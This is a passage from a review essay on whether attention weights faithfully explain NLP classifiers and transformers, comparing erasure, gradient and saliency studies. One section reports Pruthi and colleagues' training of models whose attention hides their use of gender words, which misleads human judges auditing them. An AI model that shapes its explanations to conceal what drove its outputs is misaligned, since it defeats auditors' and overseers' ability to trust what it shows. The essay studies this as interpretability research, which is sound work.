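where S is the set of erased items, A is their total weight and eᵢ is an item's attention score. The right-hand side is just the softmax over the items that remain. In Serrano and Smith's models, each score depends only on that item's own vector, so these are exactly the weights the trained attention layer would have produced if it had received only the remaining vectors. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, erasing the first item leaves weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so does running the layer on the other two alone. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights have no such property.

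Part of the objection still holds, because the encoder would have produced different vectors for a shorter text. But this is true whichever ranking is used, so it can't easily explain why gradients so often beat attention.

Serrano and Smith are more vulnerable to criticism about baselines. Their main text reports no comparison with uniform weights, so a reader can't tell whether attention improved their classifiers. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, using the same type of hierarchical network on Yelp reviews. Its accuracy was 65.8 percent with ordinary attention and 0.7 points lower with uniform weights throughout. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, attention seems unnecessary for this task.

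However, when Vashishth and colleagues trained the network with attention and made the weights uniform only at test time, it lost 8.0 points. A model can learn to depend on its attention weights even if another model would not need them. Serrano and Smith were studying models that had already learned to use attention, so it was reasonable to ask whether the weights ranked items correctly. A poor result on the uniform baseline would hardly support attention as an explanation, and would only make it harder to generalise from these tasks to ones where attention matters more.

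The two papers' tasks also differ in their number of classes, with two in all of Wiegreffe and Pinter's and five or ten in Serrano and Smith's, so figures from one paper don't apply to the other. If anything, more classes should make a decision easier to change, because the model has more alternatives. Serrano and Smith found their late decision flips all the more remarkable for this reason.

The two papers' results are compatible. Trained attention may tend to favour the positions of informative words, which would make it a good guide for a simpler model. The BiLSTM's encoder may also have copied information from those words to many other positions, so that the BiLSTM's own decision doesn't depend much on the favoured ones.

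### Tasks with two texts

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks where a model classifies one text at a time. In a paper posted in September 2019, Vashishth and colleagues argued that this caused the confusion. They compared text classification with tasks that involve a second sequence, such as answering a question about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and translation.

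The table shows some of their results for models with additive attention. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Task | Score with attention | Change with uniform weights in training and testing | Change with uniform weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
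| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by saying that attention over a single text is a gate, which multiplies each vector by a number computed from that vector alone. With two texts, the weights for one also depend on the other. They infer that weights in single-text tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so don't reflect the model's reasoning.

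This inference seems too quick. A gate that blocks one word and lets another through does affect the output, and its settings could in principle accurately record what got through. The experiments are more persuasive than the argument, but they also need careful interpretation. In the basic sentence-pair model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can influence the answer only by changing the weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give. This proves that attention is necessary in such a model, but not that the word with the highest weight mattered most. Translation is a better example, because with uniform weights the network still receives a plain average of the source sentence, yet it loses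 a third of its score.

Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's simplest test, erasing either the item with the highest attention weight or a random one. In the single-text tasks, the two erasures often had similar effects even when the weights were far apart. In the other tasks, erasing the top item had a substantially bigger effect. They didn't erase items cumulatively or compare attention with gradients, and attention had mainly failed the comparison with gradients.

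Finally, they asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. The judges approved 84 percent of the original heatmaps for IMDB and 98.5 percent for bAbI, a set of questions about short artificial stories. With the weights randomly shuffled, the model still classified 84 percent of the IMDB sample correctly, but answered only 24 percent of the bAbI questions correctly. The approval rates measure plausibility. The shuffling results are more informative about the models, and suggest that experiments on text classification understate how much attention matters in other tasks.

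That doesn't settle whether the weights rank words correctly in these tasks. Jain and Wallace had already tested question-answering models, and one version of their paper reports mean correlations between attention and gradients of only 0.19 to 0.32 for them. A model can need attention even when its attention weights agree poorly with other measures of what drove its answer.

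## From attention to other methods, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, Google researchers Bastings and Filippova published *The elephant in the interpretability room*, which questioned why anyone would use attention weights to explain predictions when other methods existed for that purpose. They argued that researchers should mostly switch to input saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the prediction through the whole model.

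In Bastings and Filippova's reading, the 2019 papers by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all tried to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction. Papers on the subject often don't say who would use that information, but Bastings and Filippova infer that it is usually a model developer. A developer wants to understand the model and perhaps improve it, so the explanation has to be faithful, and plausibility matters much less.

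Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction has no compelling reason to use attention, because researchers designed saliency methods for that purpose. Saliency methods typically cover every step from the word vectors to the output. An attention weight describes only one step in the middle, by which time the encoder may have mixed information from different words.

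Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them anyway. But a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which Bastings and Filippova consider an acceptable amount of computation. They also find it ironic that researchers had been checking attention against gradients, since a developer who trusts gradients for the check might as well use them directly.

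This is a strong argument against heatmaps over words, but it applies less well to Serrano and Smith. They asked whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it receives, and a saliency score for the word "waste" can't show this. Bastings and Filippova also present Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply as defending attention against both earlier papers, although Wiegreffe and Pinter never tested Serrano and Smith's results.

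### Three ways to score a word

Bastings and Filippova distinguish a word's sensitivity from its saliency. Sensitivity is how fast the model's probability for a class would change if the word's vector changed, before any encoder has altered that vector. It is measured by the size of the gradient of the probability with respect to the vector. Saliency is how much the word actually contributed, and they describe several ways to estimate it.

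Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector:

∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

Integrated gradients does something similar, but averages the gradient over m steps between a neutral baseline b, such as all zeros, and the real input:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

Occlusion replaces the word's vector with zeros and measures the drop in the output:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

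An invented example shows how far these can disagree. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, and the probability that a review is negative is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum of those numbers. A damning word has the value 6. One such word gives a probability of 0.998, two give 0.99999, and none gives 0.5.

| Method | Score of a single damning word | Score of each word when there are two |
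|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.015 | 0.00004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

Gradient times input gives very low scores because the probability is already close to 1 and barely changes, a problem known as saturation. Occlusion works when the prediction depends on one word, but not when either of two words is enough on its own. Serrano and Smith had run into the same problem when they erased one item at a time. Integrated gradients handles both cases here, though its scores depend on the choice of baseline.

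Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method, and they concede that all of them have faults. Occlusion gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data, so the output may drop because the input is strange and not because the word was important. Other researchers had shown that some saliency methods are unreliable. A list of scores, one per word, is also an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", since it can't show how the words interacted.

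They also think attention is still worth studying as a part of the model and may help other users. In a 2019 experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with heatmaps from attention trained with extra supervision than with random or ordinary attention heatmaps.

Serrano and Smith had used gradients too, but to rank the encoder's vectors and not the input words. Their best ranking, gradient times attention weight, turns out to be gradient times input, applied one stage later. If s = Σₜ αₜhₜ is the attention layer's output, then with the weights held fixed

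αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ = αᵢ(∇ₛf · hᵢ) = ∇ₕᵢf · hᵢ

The right-hand side is the gradient-times-input score for the encoder's vector hᵢ. Their erasure tests are therefore some evidence that this kind of score works better than attention at that layer, but not that it works for the input words, which pass through the whole encoder first.

### Changing attention through training

If attention weights reliably showed what a model uses, it should be hard to train a model that depends on a word while giving it almost no weight. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found that it was easy. One of their models read short biographies and classified the person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. They had arranged the data so that gender was a useful clue, and then added a penalty to the training objective:

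−λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr.", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

The table shows the results as percentages, with λ at 0.1. BERT is a transformer, a network with many layers of self-attention. Its attention figures come from the attention head that gave gender words the most weight. The model without an encoder applies attention directly to word vectors.

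| Model | Accuracy with gender words removed | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on gender words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on gender words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | below 0.001 |

The penalised models did better than models that never saw the gender words, so they must still have been using those words. The main exception was a sentiment task where the penalty applied to every word of the review and exempted only an irrelevant sentence. On that task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent, while BERT's stayed above 90 percent.

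Pruthi and colleagues then showed heatmaps from the BiLSTM models to three graduate students, who judged 50 examples of each kind. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. With the penalised model, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated the heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Heatmaps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training also hid the influence of gender, but scored only 1.00 because they tended to shade a single uninformative word. Three judges is very few, but the result should worry a regulator who plans to audit a model from its attention weights.

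The part of Pruthi and colleagues' study most useful for Serrano and Smith's question is its explanation of how models stayed accurate with little attention on the words that determined the label. On a second task, where those words were pronouns, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero after training. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 percent of texts correctly, because its encoder had copied the information to neighbouring positions. In that model, the low weights misleadingly suggested that the pronouns didn't matter, though they were reasonable for the vectors at those positions, which the model no longer needed.

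The model without an encoder couldn't copy anything, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent. It had learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, so they still decided the outcome despite their tiny attention weights. Here attention misranked the vectors themselves, which is the failure Serrano and Smith were looking for. But training rewarded this model for hiding what it used, which ordinary training doesn't do, so the experiment shows that attention can conceal what a model uses but doesn't measure how often this happens.

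Pruthi and colleagues say Serrano and Smith concluded against attention as an explanation because so many weights had to be removed before the model's decision changed. This summary omits Serrano and Smith's stronger evidence, the comparison with gradients.

Mohankumar and his co-authors trained models to make attention more faithful by penalizing similar hidden vectors. The models' decisions then flipped sooner when the highest attention weights were removed. The researchers also found that ordinary models gave punctuation too much attention. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 percent of the text but received 28.6 percent of the attention, which the new training cut to 3.1 percent. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp but fell slightly on sentence pairs, from 0.58 to 0.51.

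People preferred the new heatmaps in 62 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the task, which is evidence of plausibility, while the earlier flips are evidence of faithfulness. The change also lowered accuracy on some tasks, for example from 63.1 to 58.2 percent on questions about CNN articles. And it doesn't really answer Bastings and Filippova, because training a different model doesn't help a developer explain an existing one.

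Other researchers had hoped that sparse attention would be easier to interpret. Softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, but an alternative called sparsemax often does. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. A heatmap of those weights would shade only one word, which looks like a clearer explanation.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested the title question with BiLSTMs and transformers on film reviews and newsgroup posts. They measured how widely the influence on each encoder vector was spread over the input words, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For BiLSTMs on IMDb, the average was 0.71 with softmax attention and 0.72 with sparse attention (sparsemax), so a single highlighted position could still reflect much of the review. Making attention sparser also reduced its correlation with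 the importance of the input words on IMDb.

In every model, attention correlated better with gradient scores for the encoder's vectors than with those for the input words. Part of the difference is arithmetic, as with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, because a vector's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Erasure doesn't have this problem. The result is therefore better evidence for Meister and colleagues' conclusion that importance at the attention layer doesn't carry over to the words than for the narrow claim that Serrano and Smith tested.

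### Serrano's tests of saliency methods

In her 2024 dissertation, Sofia Serrano retells the attention study with its conclusion unchanged and writes that later research by others "in aggregate finds similarly mixed results". She also warns against training explanations on human feedback, because people can judge which words they would have used themselves but not which ones the model used.

A later chapter tests two saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova had described and that take little compute: the size of the gradient, and gradient times input. The tests use three language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo. Because these tests concern input words, Serrano could use sentences where she knew which words the model needed, which had been impossible for the attention layer.

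Some of the sentences test grammar. In "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the verb is "hasn't" rather than "haven't" because it must agree with "niece", and "senators" is a distraction. For these sentences, the methods had to explain why the model preferred one verb form to the other. Other sentences, which the models generated, name a book and its protagonist. A model that correctly produces "Pip" must have used at least part of the title *Great Expectations*.

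Each method ranks all the words or word pieces that come before the one it explains. The table shows the average share of that ranking a reader must go through, starting from the top, to reach a piece of the evidence. Lower shares are better.

| Test | Model | Gradient times input | Size of gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Llama 2 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Grammar | Mistral | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
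| Grammar | OLMo | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Books | Llama 2 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Books | Mistral | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Books | OLMo | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

On grammar, the size of the gradient was clearly better than chance for Llama 2 and Mistral. On books, neither method beat a random order by more than 0.01 for any model, and the size of the gradient did much worse than random. Serrano suspected that the grammar sentences were too odd to be a fair test, so she repeated the test with more natural sentences written by the models, but her recommendations stayed the same. She concluded that anyone choosing a saliency method should test it on their own model and on the kind of information they want to find.

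These results are awkward for Bastings and Filippova, because a method built to find important words may still fail to find them without the developer knowing. But the book test may be a bit harsh, since the methods no longer had to explain a choice between two words. A high score for "protagonist" could be correct, because that word leads the model to produce a name in the first place. Mistral's book test also had only 38 sentences, and Serrano didn't test integrated gradients or occlusion.

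The dissertation's plans for future research include how to choose metrics for such tests and how to check explanations that a model writes in ordinary language. When Serrano joined Lafayette College's faculty in 2024, she said in a profile published by the college that she was now working on explaining large models in ways useful to the people trying to understand them. She said that for language models to benefit society most, "they need to be understandable".

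### Attention in transformers

Most of the 2019 experiments used models with one or two attention layers, so it was obvious which weights to display. Transformers have far more. In their joint talk in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces about 160,000 separate sets of attention weights in a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. Serrano describes the same problem, and says that much research on transformers has therefore looked for broad patterns in attention instead of linking particular weights to particular outputs.

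By the time of the talk, the two former opponents agreed on most things. Jain and Wiegreffe said that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views. They also mentioned a different approach from their joint 2020 paper, in which a system uses attention scores to select some of the words and then classifies the text from those words.

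They called attention "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations" for the tasks that now interest researchers, such as questions that need several steps of reasoning. They still thought attention was important for understanding how transformers work in general, for example how some heads copy earlier text.

Some researchers have since tried to explain single outputs using all of a model's attention heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from the observation that heads differ in what they do and in how useful they are. It cites Serrano and Smith for the unreliability of raw weights, and proposes learning to predict from the weights the effect of deleting each earlier token, the kind of erasure Serrano and Smith had used to test attention. The method is meant to save computation, because deleting tokens one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each,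 and gradients need considerable extra computation and memory. Bastings and Filippova had dismissed concerns about the computation a backward pass takes, which was easier to do with the models of 2020.

Gradient methods have also kept improving. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested new gradient methods on six language models by removing tokens. Two of the new methods significantly outperformed established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Serrano's poor results with two old methods may therefore be weak evidence about the newest ones.

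Two studies from the summer of 2026 intervene in transformers to test how much attention weights matter. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation. Adding commas at clause boundaries had improved some predictions, which suggested that these tokens help. To test whether they help by attracting attention, the researchers added up to 2 to each function token's attention score in every layer and head. Before rescaling, an increase of 2 multiplies the token's weight by e², or about 7.4.

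Average attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent at short distances in the two models for which Dangal and Shakya report figures. Predictions from GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model didn't improve, a larger LLaMA model possibly got worse, and the gains and losses in OPT, another language model, roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that attention increased at the longer distances where they found no benefit, and they tested the LLaMA models with only two random seeds each.

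The study is presented as part of the 2019 debate, but it has little bearing on Serrano and Smith's claim. It tests whether more attention to a whole class of tokens would help, not whether the model's own weights rank tokens correctly by importance. The new weights also come from outside the model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about Jain and Wallace's detached weights applies here.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) compares raw attention weights with scores that also account for the vectors the weights multiply, including their relative size and direction. It removes more and more tokens according to each score and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. This graded measure avoids the problem that Serrano and Smith had foreseen with decision flips in language modelling. The new contribution weights beat raw attention at every removal rate, on every model and dataset tested.

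Serrano and Smith's gradient rankings had exposed the same weakness in much smaller classifiers, which is that an attention weight carries no information about the vector it multiplies. The comparison shows that attention weights are a worse guide than a score that includes this information, but not that they are useless.
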